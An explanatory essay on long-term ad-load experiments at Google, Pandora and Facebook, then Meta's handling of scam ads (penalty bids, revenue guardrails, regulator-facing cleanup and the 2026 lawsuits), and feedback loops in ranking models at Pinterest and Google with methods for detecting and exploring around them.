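In the passage Gwern quotes, the researchers estimated that users would respond so well that "the long-term revenue change would be a net positive". The chart of the staged launch shows the click rate rising by up to about 20%, but the researchers give no figures for the short-term revenue loss, the long-term gain, or how much more people searched. Readers therefore know only the direction of the revenue change that Google forecast, and don't have the data to check it.

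Google's trial exhibit includes a second case, called Melting Pot, which is undated and may overlap with the mobile launches. This set of quality-oriented changes to the auction greatly reduced the ad load by raising reserve prices. Revenue per thousand queries fell sharply at first but recovered after several weeks, and total revenue recovered after several months. People also learned to search about 0.4% more. The sizes of the revenue changes are also missing, but the presentation was internal, so Google's staff had less reason to exaggerate the result than they would in a public paper.

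A witness at the trial was asked whether more ads would increase Google's revenue and replied, "In the very short term, yes", according to another transcript from The Capitol Forum (2023). He then talked about long-term value to advertisers and the business. A policy like Melting Pot requires managers to accept several bad months, and the code yellow of 2019 shows how hard that can be.

### Years of error or a refinement?

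Readers disagree about what the 50% cut implies. A blog post, *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), concludes that most websites show more ads than would maximise their long-term profit, because most companies don't measure the delayed effects properly. A harsher critic, in an online discussion of the paper, said that Google had been selling ads for well over a decade and had just discovered that it could make more money by halving them on phones. If Google's earlier long-term testing had worked, the critic argued, the new experiments would have found the ad load already about right.

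An engineer who worked on Google's display ads at the time defended the company in the same discussion, speaking for himself. He pointed out that the research on ads blindness went back to at least 2007 and that Google had run similar experiments on desktop computers before phones. By his figure, phones made up only about 10% of traffic in 2013, and much less of revenue. Earlier experiments might have been impossible because Google couldn't reliably follow the same person before people began signing in to search.

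He mainly argued that the launches changed which ads Google showed, as well as how many. Suppose an advertiser will pay a great deal to run an ad that puts people off all ads. A company that only raises its minimum score will drop weaker bidders and keep this advertiser. To remove the ad, the company has to estimate the harm done by each ad separately, which is difficult even with good experiments. On this reading, Google's ad load had been reasonable given its tools, and better tools made a lower load profitable.

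Melting Pot fits his account of the mechanism, since Google cut the ad load through quality reserves. It also partly supports the critics, because a dramatic cut that pays for itself within months means that the previous load was well above the most profitable one, whether or not anyone could have known it. Both sides accept that Google would have left the load where it was if it had relied on ordinary A/B tests.

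Gwern tried to work out the missing figure for how much more people searched. If ads per query fall by half and clicks per ad rise by 18%, queries must rise by about 69% to keep revenue constant (1 ÷ (0.5 × 1.18) = 1.69). After some adjustments, he estimated the effect of ads on search use at 50–70%, far above anything found elsewhere.

Gwern's estimate is probably much too high. The 18% comes from one launch, while the 50% cut took several. Four launches that each removed 16% of the ads and raised clicks per ad by 18% would halve the load and leave total clicks only about 3% lower, even if people searched no more than before. The average price of a click may also have changed. The estimate would also require people to make many more queries for each task, which is usually a sign that something is wrong with a search engine.

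### Pandora: the right sign and the wrong size

Pandora, an American music service, ran a longer and better documented experiment. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers almost 35 million listeners over 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora assigned nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, to three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. A control group of another 10% got the usual ad load. The actual differences in ad load were smaller than planned, because Pandora often had no suitable ad to play and the experiment covered only its mobile apps.

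A 10% higher ad load reduced listening by about 0.2% in the first month and about 0.7% by the end of the experiment. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, so a one-month test would have shown less than a third of it. Most of the decline came from people listening on fewer days or giving up Pandora entirely, and only about 18% came from shorter listening on the days they used it. In a later experiment on more than seven million Pandora users, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) again found that listening took over a year to stabilise.

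| | Lowest ad load | Control group | Highest ad load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads per hour | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Hours listened in the final month (control = 100) | 101.8 | 100 | 97.1 |
| Approximate ads heard (control = 100) | 77 | 100 | 134 |

The last row, the product of the other two, suggests a different conclusion from Google's. After 21 months, people with the highest ad load listened about 3% less but still heard roughly a third more ads. More of them also bought the ad-free subscription, which cost $4.99 a month. The higher load would have kept earning more unless the price of an ad fell by about a quarter. Goli and colleagues do not report revenue, and Pandora let them publish on the understanding that they would not discuss what the company should do.

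The short test at Pandora would therefore have mismeasured the cost but might still have led to the right decision. The difference from Google may be partly due to what each platform sells. Google earns nothing from a search ad unless someone clicks, so ad blindness directly reduces its revenue. Pandora sold its audio ads through advance contracts, and a listener who has stopped paying attention still counts as having heard the ad. Ad blindness might therefore hurt advertisers first and affect Pandora only if they noticed.

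### More evidence from feeds and websites

Results from other sites vary with the kind of ad. For three months in 2018, LinkedIn tested showing 102 million users one ad for every three, six or nine items in its mobile feed. Gwern interprets the results as showing that denser ads clearly reduced use of the feed and had little net effect on revenue. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* used three natural experiments at Yahoo, covering ten million people, and found that people avoided the site after seeing intrusive ads on its front page.

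Gwern also tested a banner ad on his own website for most of 2017, turning it on or off in random two-day blocks. He estimated that showing the ad to everyone would reduce traffic by 14%, and removed it because it earned only about $30 a month. Switching the ad for the whole site at once let him include traffic lost because readers share fewer links to pages with ads. However, a reader who left for good in March because of the ad would be missing in April whether it was on or off, so this design can't measure slow learning by readers.

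One search experiment found the opposite of ad blindness. Navdeep Sahni and Charles Zhang used five months of data from 2017 on a widely used American search engine, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *What people really think about search engine ads*. One group saw about 17% fewer ads than the other. Goli and colleagues report that the people who saw more ads used the search engine more, perhaps because the ads gave them useful information. More use can be a bad sign on a search engine, as it was at Bing. But the finding is compatible with Google's, since Hohnhold and colleagues also found that good ads make people more willing to click.

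### Facebook users who never saw ads

Since 2013 Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random group of users, assigned when they open an account. Such a long-running *long-term holdout* is very unusual. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) compared this group with ordinary users in 2022. At the time of the study, the group made up 0.5% of all users.

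Users who saw the normal number of ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than users who saw almost no ads. This loss of engagement is real but small compared with the revenue from ads, which bring in over 97% of Meta's income. The comparison covers only these two ad levels, so it can't show whether Facebook would earn more with slightly fewer or slightly more ads.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then measured how much people valued the service. They offered each of 53,166 users in 13 countries money to stop using Facebook for a month, and told them the offer might be carried out. The median user would have accepted about $31.04 in the group with ads and $31.95 in the group without. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the study would probably have detected a difference of more than $3.18. Ads therefore seem to have reduced the time people spent on Facebook without making it much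 less valuable to them. This is another reason to be wary of using time as a proxy for satisfaction.

The survey reached only people who were still active. If ads had driven some users away over the years, the group with ads would be left with the people who minded ads least. This sampling loop, which Pagan and colleagues describe, could hide part of the harm. Several of the researchers also worked for Meta.

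An outside experiment points the same way. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, recruited 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension on their computers. For one group, the extension hid ads, cutting the ad load by 82%. Active time rose by only 6% over six weeks, and the effects stayed small through 19 weeks. Volunteers who install research software may not be typical, but the result is not far from that of Facebook's own nine-year holdout, in which people without ads spent about 10% more time on Facebook.

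For another group, the extension kept the number of ads the same but replaced each ad with one that Facebook had chosen for someone else. Clicks on ads fell sharply. In the long run, active time and the amount of content people viewed both fell by 13%. This drop in use was larger than the increase from removing most of the ads. The result agrees with Google's finding that ad quality matters, although Google measured relevance and landing pages, while this experiment changed only how well the ads matched the person.

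Ad load also differs between users, and in the same study, stable differences of this kind accounted for about two thirds of the daily variation in Facebook's ad load. A platform can show more ads to people who tolerate them and fewer to people who might leave, so a test of the average load may not reveal that the load is too high for some users. Goli, Reiley and Zhang studied this kind of personalisation at Pandora and found that shifting ads from some listeners to others could raise subscription profits without reducing advertising profits, though it might leave listeners worse off.

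*Advertising and the Cost of Search* (Acquisti, Cheyre and Firullo, 2026) describes an experiment, registered in August 2026, that covers people's ordinary browsing across many websites. For three months, one group has its display ads blocked and another gets ads that are not personalised. Google's studies of ad blindness typically last about as long, but a three-month experiment at Pandora would have ended before most of the effect on listening appeared.

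## Meta: scam ads and a limit on lost revenue

A search engine that shows poor ads eventually loses clicks, so long experiments can measure the effect in its own logs. Losses from fraud are harder to find there. If someone taps a Facebook ad for a fake investment fund and sends the fund $5,000, Meta collects its fee and logs a click and perhaps a conversion, but it doesn't have the bank statement that shows the victim's loss.

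Meta's staff wrote about such ads at length in internal documents. Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters reported on the documents in November and December 2025, in prize-winning articles available on the Pulitzer Prizes website.

### How one click leads to more scam ads

According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system picks ads to suit each person's interests and a click counts as interest. Suppose an ad for a fake investment fund bids $1 a click and the model predicts that 1% of viewers will click. The ad is worth $10 per thousand views and loses to a shoe ad worth $20. For a man who has already clicked on two similar scam ads, the model predicts a 3% chance of a click. The scam ad is then worth $30 per thousand views, so he sees it instead of the shoe ad.

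Yahoo's click model learned from accidental taps, whereas this man's click was deliberate. The system may well be correct in predicting that he is more likely to click, but it has no record of what happened to him afterwards. Pan and colleagues would call this an error of scope. A more accurate click model would make the problem worse by finding likely victims faster.

In a December 2024 document, Meta staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Another document from late 2024 put the revenue from these ads at about $7 billion a year. Together, the two estimates imply that Meta earned about $1.28 per thousand views of these ads. Staff also projected in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods, such as illegal casinos and prohibited medical products, would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. Andy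 Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10.1% "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later arrived at a lower figure, but he declined to give it.

User complaints could feed information about some of the harm back into the system. In 2023, however, Meta's safety staff estimated that users sent about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. The staff hoped to reduce that to 75%. These reports were about messages, not paid ads, but Meta was discarding its most direct evidence of fraud.

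Meta's written rules also failed to cover many scams. Police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples in the autumn of 2024, and staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The rest, such as ads for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

### A ban at 95% and a surcharge below it

Before an auction, Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta bans the advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%. If the software gives each of a thousand advertisers a 90% probability, and its estimates are accurate, about 900 fraudsters stay on the platform.

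The threshold implies a judgement about two kinds of mistake. Let p be the probability of fraud, H the harm from leaving a fraudster active and C the harm from banning an honest business. A ban does more good than harm when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

At p = 0.95, the two sides are equal if C is 19 times H. A company that had no other tool and banned advertisers only when p was above 95% would therefore be treating one wrongful ban as at least as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in business. That ratio is hard to defend if H includes the victims' savings, even though a wrongful ban can ruin a small shop.

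In 2024 Meta also began to charge likely scammers below the threshold more to win an auction, a surcharge it calls a "penalty bid". In an invented example, a scam ad is worth $30 per thousand views to the person who placed it. It competes for four blocks of a thousand views, where the best honest ad is worth $18, $22, $24 and $25 respectively and the second-best is always worth $16. Meta divides the scam ad's score by 1.5, lowering it from $30 to $20, and each winner pays just enough to beat the next-highest score.

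| | No penalty | Penalty bid | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the scam ad wins | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Scammer pays | $89 | $27 | $0 |
| Honest advertisers pay | $0 | $60 | $64 |
| Meta's total revenue | $89 | $87 | $64 |
| Meta's revenue per thousand scam views | $22.25 | $27 | – |

With the penalty, the scam ad wins only the first block, and it has to pay $27 instead of $18 because its score is the price divided by 1.5. The penalty removes three quarters of the scam views. Meta earns more from each remaining one and loses only 2% of its total revenue.

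The result depends on how much the best honest ads are worth. If they were worth $14, $16, $18 and $25, the scam ad would still win three of the four blocks. The scammer's payments would fall only from $73 to $72, and Meta's total revenue would rise by 26%.

A penalty costs Meta less than a ban because the scammer's bid stays in the auction and keeps the price higher. In the table, three honest advertisers pay $20 instead of $16 because they have to outbid a probable scammer. The penalty works best against the scams that earn least. Scammers who take more from each victim can afford to bid more, and some of them will win even after the penalty.

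In principle, a high enough surcharge would stop every scam ad. Scammers can't take more than their victims lose, so a surcharge equal to the victims' losses would leave no profit. But Meta doesn't know those losses, and it keeps the surcharge. Google's "blindness" cost also leaves out what users lose.

Stone said that tests in the months after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall, which matches the pattern in the table, but he gave no figures. In Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, Casey Newton questioned how meaningful a drop in reports is when Meta's own staff had found that the company failed to act on most valid reports. People may stop reporting scams if they expect no response.

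Meta also gave more chances to advertisers who spent a lot. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, according to a 2024 document, while some "High Value Accounts" stayed active with more than 500 strikes. Beijing Tengze Technology was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers when staff found that over half its ads broke the rules on deception, and Meta responded by charging it more. Meta later cut ties with Beijing Tengze, whose listed headquarters did not exist.

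### What Meta was prepared to lose

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest ads counted towards the limit. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

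This guardrail was unusual because it limited how much revenue a safety team could give up to protect users. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that staff classed as a higher legal risk, so the $135 million limit was about 4% of the revenue from those ads alone.

In October 2024, Meta executives presented a "moderate" approach to reducing the problem to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. They then settled on cutting the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. The first cut alone is 2.8% of revenue, almost 19 times the 0.15% limit. The two figures are compatible if the limit applied to the net loss, because Meta sells the freed ad space to someone else. In the table, a ban removes $89 of scam revenue but costs Meta only $25. For the same reason,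 Meta would lose less than a tenth of its revenue if every prohibited ad vanished.

A more thorough remedy is to verify the identity of every advertiser. Google began doing this in 2020 and says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta's staff estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion to set up and reduce total revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion a year at the 2024 level. They thought Meta could introduce it in any country in less than six weeks. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and said that 70% of revenue now comes from advertisers Meta considers verified.

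Staff expected fines of up to $1 billion, and one wrote in November 2024 that the $3.5 billion in half-yearly income almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement over scam ads. According to the same document, Meta's leadership decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone said this isn't company policy.

### Blocked in Taiwan, shown elsewhere

Taiwan required Meta to verify all advertisers there and set a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company complied. In Meta's own tests in the few markets that require verification, scam ads fell immediately by as much as 29%. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reports that investment scam ads fell by 96% over a year, but the ministry had also introduced its own AI scanner and a public reporting portal.

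Many fraudulent campaigns target several countries at once. When Meta blocked one in Taiwan, the delivery system spent the campaign's budget on users in the remaining countries. According to a March 2025 document, the lost revenue was "redistributed/rerouted", and the harm would be too.

Nobody had to decide to send Taiwan's scam ads abroad, because a system that maximises results within a budget moves to the next-best audience when it loses the best one. A test in one country therefore overstates both the reduction in scams and the revenue lost through verification. If 100 scam ads disappear in Taiwan and 80 reappear elsewhere, a local test would show 100 fewer scam ads, although the worldwide total fell by only 20. Its estimate of lost revenue would also include all 100. Measuring the full effect of verification would require a rule that covers all the countries.

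### The crackdown on Chinese advertisers

Meta can't operate its social networks in China, but Chinese companies paid Meta over $18 billion in 2024 for ads aimed at people abroad. Meta calculated that about 19% of this money came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a special team, and in the second half of 2024 the share fell to 9%.

The team was then told to pause. A late 2024 document attributes this to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure and had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China.

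The share fell by half within months of stricter enforcement starting and rose again within months of it ending, so Meta knew of methods that worked. This was not a controlled experiment, however, because several rules changed at once and scammers were adapting throughout.

One of the weaker rules concerned ads bought through Meta's large Chinese agencies. When software flagged such an ad, the ad kept running until a person had reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. In May 2025 staff found 800 accounts that had placed $28 million of prohibited ads in a month. The rule had protected more than 75% of that spending. When a staff member asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, a colleague said it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team first checked that the colleagues responsible for ad growth wouldn't object, then proposed closing accounts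 that brought in $2.8 million a month, a tenth of the $28 million. Stone said that the figures were not final and that Meta removed dozens of accounts.

Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's business integrity work, suggested a simpler rule in an interview with Lazarus (2025), *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic*. He said Meta could measure the share of bad ads from each agency and drop the worst agencies.

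### Cleaning up the regulators' searches

Regulators need a proxy too, because they can't see what Meta shows each user. In Japan they searched Meta's Ad Library, a public database of its ads, for signs of fraud. Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify all advertisers. Its staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people used to find scams in the library, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Soon staff were finding fewer than 100 in a week, and they found none in the last four days of the effort. A Japanese legislator praised the improvement, and Japan didn't impose the requirement. Meta then built lists of likely search terms for other countries.

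Stone replied that there is nothing misleading about removing scam ads, since Meta deletes them from its platforms as well as from the library. That is true of the ads it found, but the searches were useful to regulators as a sample of all the ads on Facebook and Instagram. If Meta removes nine in ten scams that match the regulators' keywords and one in ten of the others, scams in the search results fall by 90%, while the overall fall may be close to 10%. This was reward hacking by people rather than by an algorithm, and staff described part of the aim as changing the "prevalence perception" of scams.

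### A flaw in the system or a decision

The click loop would run even if no one at Meta knew about it, and the rerouting from Taiwan is just as automatic. Meta's ad-writing tools may add to the problem. When Horwitz placed a test ad promising a return of 10% a week, Meta's software generated ten new versions, including one that read, "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" It also offered to run them all and move his money to whichever performed best.

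The enforcement rules are different because people set them. Staff had estimates of the harm and had measured the effect of a remedy in Taiwan, and a team had halved the problem in China. The usual cure for reward hacking is to find and repair the flaw in the metric. Meta's staff had found the flaw, but managers limited the repair because of its cost. If the company is itself an optimiser, its managers are part of the optimisation process. But unlike a click model, they could consider victims' losses before those losses appeared in a log.

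Meta's defence is partly convincing. The leaked documents are only a selection, and a plan to cut revenue from prohibited ads by over 40% in three years shows more than indifference. A lower threshold would hurt honest advertisers, who can't easily appeal to anyone but Meta. Stone says user reports of scam ads fell by 58% in 18 months. But these points don't explain the China figures well, because enforcement there had been working.

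Leathern argues that the policy may also be bad for Meta, because people who distrust ads respond less to all of them. This loss would be slow, like ads blindness. Meta could measure it by showing no suspected scams to a long-term holdout group and comparing that group's clicks on honest ads with other users' clicks. If he is right, a limit on revenue lost over six months protects short-term revenue at the expense of long-term revenue.

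### The lawsuits of 2026

Governments, users and a consumer group have taken Meta to court, often relying on what Reuters found. Meta disputes their allegations.

The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta in Washington, DC, on 21 April 2026. It alleges that Meta charges high-risk advertisers more instead of removing them and shows their ads to the people most likely to engage, according to *Consumer Federation of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a page by Tech Justice Law, one of the firms that filed the case. In its *Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026), Meta argues that the court has no jurisdiction and that the complaint contains no valid claim.

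Santa Clara County in California followed with a civil case against Meta on 11 May. BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta's Role* (2026), a release by a law firm acting for the county, contains the most direct allegation about the loop, which is that Meta's algorithms steer deceptive ads towards people who clicked on scam ads before. The county also alleges that fraudulent bids raise prices for small businesses, as in the auction example, and it wants restitution and civil penalties.

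The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, and on 22 October Rhode Island became the first US state to do so. The Rhode Island Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* that Meta knowingly used account data to help advertisers reach vulnerable people. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one of the state's examples, an ad that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. The state wants the court to appoint a monitor.

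Users have also sued Meta. Three people from Florida, Georgia and Illinois allege that it helped to create, place and target fraudulent crypto ads (Kitson, 2026, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*). In November, Sean Evans filed a class action alleging, among other things, that Meta steered victims of crypto scams towards ads for fake recovery services (Richards, 2026, *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads*). If the claim is true, the ad system had learned to show ads for a second fraud to people who had just lost money.

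Some courts have sided with Meta. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams and Meta's AI tools. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that he found federal securities law barred the plaintiffs' state claims. That finding doesn't settle what the tools did. Another federal judge dismissed a suit over fraudulent property ads the same month, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). In a case before a federal appeals court, Meta argues that its terms of service never promised to keep users from all misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

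Meta also relies on Section 230, a US law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta used the law against a suit over investment ads that showed the faces of real financial advisers. The Consumer Federation disputes that the law gives Meta such broad immunity, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). Section 230 may be why so many plaintiffs allege that Meta helped to write and target the ads. If a court accepts that choosing the audience is Meta's own conduct, Meta could become liable for the click loop itself.

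The largest financial threat comes from Europe. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, by failing to assess and reduce the risk of scam ads. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding and said it had removed 159 million ads in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or roughly $12 billion based on 2025 revenue of about $201 billion. That is about twelve times the most that Meta's staff had expected to pay in penalties.

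The remedies in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) include advertiser verification and an exchange of warning signals with banks. Banks hear from customers who have lost money, so their reports could give Meta the information missing from its click logs.

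## Pinterest and Google: models trained on their own choices

Meta would learn from bank reports what happened after a click. Recommenders also lack data from before the click, because the items they don't show get no labels. Over several rounds of retraining, an item that got ahead by chance can stay ahead as a result.

Suppose a cooking site lists two equally appealing recipes, A and B, and 10% of the people who notice either one click on it. Everyone notices the top recipe, but only 40% notice the one below it. In the first round of 10,000 pages, the site orders the recipes at random, and A happens to be on top on 5,050 of them. After each round, the site recalculates both click rates over all pages so far and puts the recipe with the higher rate on top throughout the next round of 10,000 pages.

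| Round | Pages with A on top | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | A's click rate so far | B's click rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,050 | 703 | 697 | 7.03% | 6.97% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 9.7% | 4.3% |

A lead of six clicks decides the order of every later page, and by round 10 recipe A looks more than twice as good as B. More data won't correct the error, because the two rates approach 10% and 4%. If the page showed only one recipe, B would get no more views and its score would never change.

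### Being seen and being liked

A common way to model this splits a click into two parts:

P(click) = P(seen | position) × P(liked | item)

"Liked" here means the person would click on the item if they noticed it. Recipe B's click rate of 4% is 40% × 10%, so dividing it by 40% gives its true appeal of 10%. *Position bias* is the tendency of items in better positions to get more clicks, whatever their quality.

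The correction works only if the site knows that 40% of people notice the second position. It can measure that share by shuffling the order, but average click rates from ordinary logs are misleading because a good ranker puts better items higher. Suppose the top items appeal to 12% of people and the second ones to 10%. Their click rates are 12% and 4%, which makes it look as if only a third of people notice the second position. Dividing 4% by a third gives 12%, so the second items wrongly appear as appealing as the top ones.

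How many clicks an item gets also depends on the items shown beside it. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) distinguishes overexposure, where some items appear more often than others, from competition, where some items tend to appear beside popular or unpopular alternatives. For example, a decent recipe that always appears next to a famous one will get few clicks in any position. Models of how people choose among all the items on a page can reduce both problems.

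### Pinterest's Related Pins

On Pinterest, people save images, called pins, to collections called boards. When someone opens a pin, the Related Pins feature shows them similar ones. By 2017, the feature accounted for over 40% of everything people saved or saw on the service, according to *Related Pins at Pinterest* (Liu, Rogers and colleagues, 2017).

The team's first attempt to learn from its logs was Memboost, which remembers how well each result did for each pin that people opened. It corrects for position with

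score = log((actions + α) ÷ (expected actions + α))

Actions are clicks, saves and other responses, each with its own weight. To get the expected number of actions, Pinterest multiplies the number of times a result appeared at each rank by the average response rate at that rank. The constant α keeps the scores of results with few views close to zero. The averages come from ordinary logs, so the score can underrate good pins that usually appear near the top.

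Pinterest then trained a model to rank about 1,000 candidates for each opened pin. This first ranker made people over 30% more likely to save and click results. Its training logs came from a period when no trained model had ordered the results. Over the following months, the logs filled up with pins that the new ranker had put near the top. Another model trained with the same features on the latest logs couldn't beat the one already in use.

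Liu and colleagues suspected that the training pins no longer resembled the pins that the model had to rank. The first ranker was trained on both good and poor matches. It then ranked poor matches too low for users to see, so its successors' training data contained few of them. The successors still had to identify poor matches among the 1,000 candidates.

A simulation of search ads at Microsoft shows how much a model's training data can come to differ from the pool of ads it chooses from. In *Modeling and Simultaneously Removing Bias via Adversarial Neural Networks* (Moore, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2018), 10% of the simulated ads in the pool would get a click. In each round, a model picked the top two ads from each of 250 large sets of candidates, and the next model trained on the picks from the last two rounds. After 100 rounds, the click rate in the training data was about 43%.

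To break the loop, Pinterest set aside a small percentage of traffic and showed those requests a random sample of the candidates in random order. Each user got unranked results for only a small share of the pins they opened. Models trained on this data did better than models trained on the much larger ordinary logs. This supports the team's explanation, but shuffling also removes position bias, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

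Liu and colleagues say that the unranked results were of lower quality, but they give no figures for the loss, the gain or the share of traffic. Since the first ranker raised saves and clicks by 30%, going back to unranked results would lose roughly 23% of them on the affected requests (1 − 1/1.30). If 1% of requests got unranked results, Pinterest would lose about 0.23% overall, or somewhat more if later rankers were better than the first. A new model trained on the data would have to improve results by only about a quarter of a per cent to make up for that loss.

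The same problem affected new sources of candidates. If a new source didn't improve results, its pins might have been poor, or the ranker might never have learned to score them. Pinterest therefore added a new source's pins to the training data for a while before testing the source. Pins in languages other than English had little past engagement, so models ranked them low. By changing the candidate lists and swapping in local copies of the same image, the team raised the share of results in the user's own language from 9% to 54% in its main international markets.

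Pinterest knowingly left one feedback loop in place. If a new ranker in an A/B test found a good result, Memboost could store it and show it to the control group as well, making the new ranker look less useful than it was. The team accepted this because Memboost raised engagement so much.

### Google's noise test

Pinterest noticed its loop because a new model failed. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013), Google researchers propose a way to look for loops before anything goes wrong. Their example is a model that estimates whether a search result is news, partly from its click-through rate. If the search engine promotes results with high estimates, they get more clicks and their estimates rise further. In a large company many models feed into one another, and engineers can't list every route by which a prediction might influence a later one. The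 test works without such a list:

1. The model makes a prediction ŷ for each item. Engineers add a small random number ν and publish ŷ + ν instead.
2. In the next period, the model makes new predictions from fresh data, which the published numbers may have affected.
3. Engineers estimate what the new prediction would usually be for an item with that ŷ, and subtract it.
4. They test whether the remainder depends on ν.

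Today's and tomorrow's predictions are almost always strongly correlated, so correlation alone proves nothing. But ν is random. If it is related to tomorrow's predictions, publishing it must have changed something. The model behind the test is

next prediction = next prediction without feedback + f(published prediction)

In the simplest case, f(y) = βy, and the estimate is

β = covariance(remainder, ν) ÷ variance(ν)

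A β of 0.1 means that raising today's prediction by 1 raises tomorrow's by 0.1. The standard error is about s ÷ (σ√n), where s is the standard deviation of the remainder, σ is that of the added noise and n is the number of items. Wager and colleagues measure predictions in log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). On that scale, noise of 0.1 would turn a predicted 5% into 5.5%. With 100,000 items and an s of 0.5, the standard error is 0.016, so a β of 0.1 would be easy to detect. Skipping step 3 would weaken the test. If the raw predictions had a standard deviation of 2, the standard error would be four times as large.

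Feedback may also be uneven, for example if the search engine promotes only results that score above some threshold. For such cases, the researchers fit a flexible curve for f that can jump at a point chosen in advance.

The method assumes that feedback simply adds to the next prediction and depends only on the last published prediction. The formula for the standard error assumes that items don't affect each other, though results on a search page compete for clicks. The test also can't measure the average level of feedback, so it would miss a loop that raised all predictions by the same amount.

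The pilot study used a classifier that was running in a search engine, but the feedback was artificial. The researchers added it to historical logs using about half a dozen rules that deliberately broke the assumption that feedback is additive. With noise of 0.1 and about 50,000 items over five simulated periods, the method recovered the shape of the feedback, though not perfectly. It also worked in six simpler simulations, including one with no feedback. The pilot shows that the method can find a loop of known shape, but not how common such loops are in live systems.

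### Paying to explore

Showing random results costs more in advertising than on Pinterest, because each bad choice loses a sale. Moore and colleagues write that medium-term and even short-term revenue losses are increasingly unacceptable, so an ad system can rarely collect enough random data to be useful.

*Bandit* methods explore more efficiently by concentrating on items whose value is uncertain. They matter most for underrated ads, which might otherwise get no more views. An ad with a true click rate of 2% has a 36% chance of getting no clicks in its first 50 views, so many good ads will look bad at first.

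At the Chinese company Alibaba, Du, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration in Online Advertising Systems with Deep Uncertainty-Aware Learning*, built a click model that estimates its own uncertainty. One way to use that estimate is to rank ads by an optimistic guess:

score = bid × σ(μ + κu)

Here μ is the predicted log-odds of a click, u is the uncertainty, κ sets how much the uncertainty counts, and σ converts log-odds back to a probability. Suppose two ads have the same bid. The model predicts a 2% chance of a click for an established ad, with u = 0.05, and 1.5% for a new one, with u = 0.5. With κ = 1, the scores excluding the bid are 2.1% and 2.4%, so the new ad wins. If its uncertainty later falls to 0.05 and the prediction stays at 1.5%, it scores 1.6% and loses.

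The other way, Thompson sampling, replaces the optimistic guess with a random draw from the range of plausible values. In this example the new ad would win about 28% of the time.

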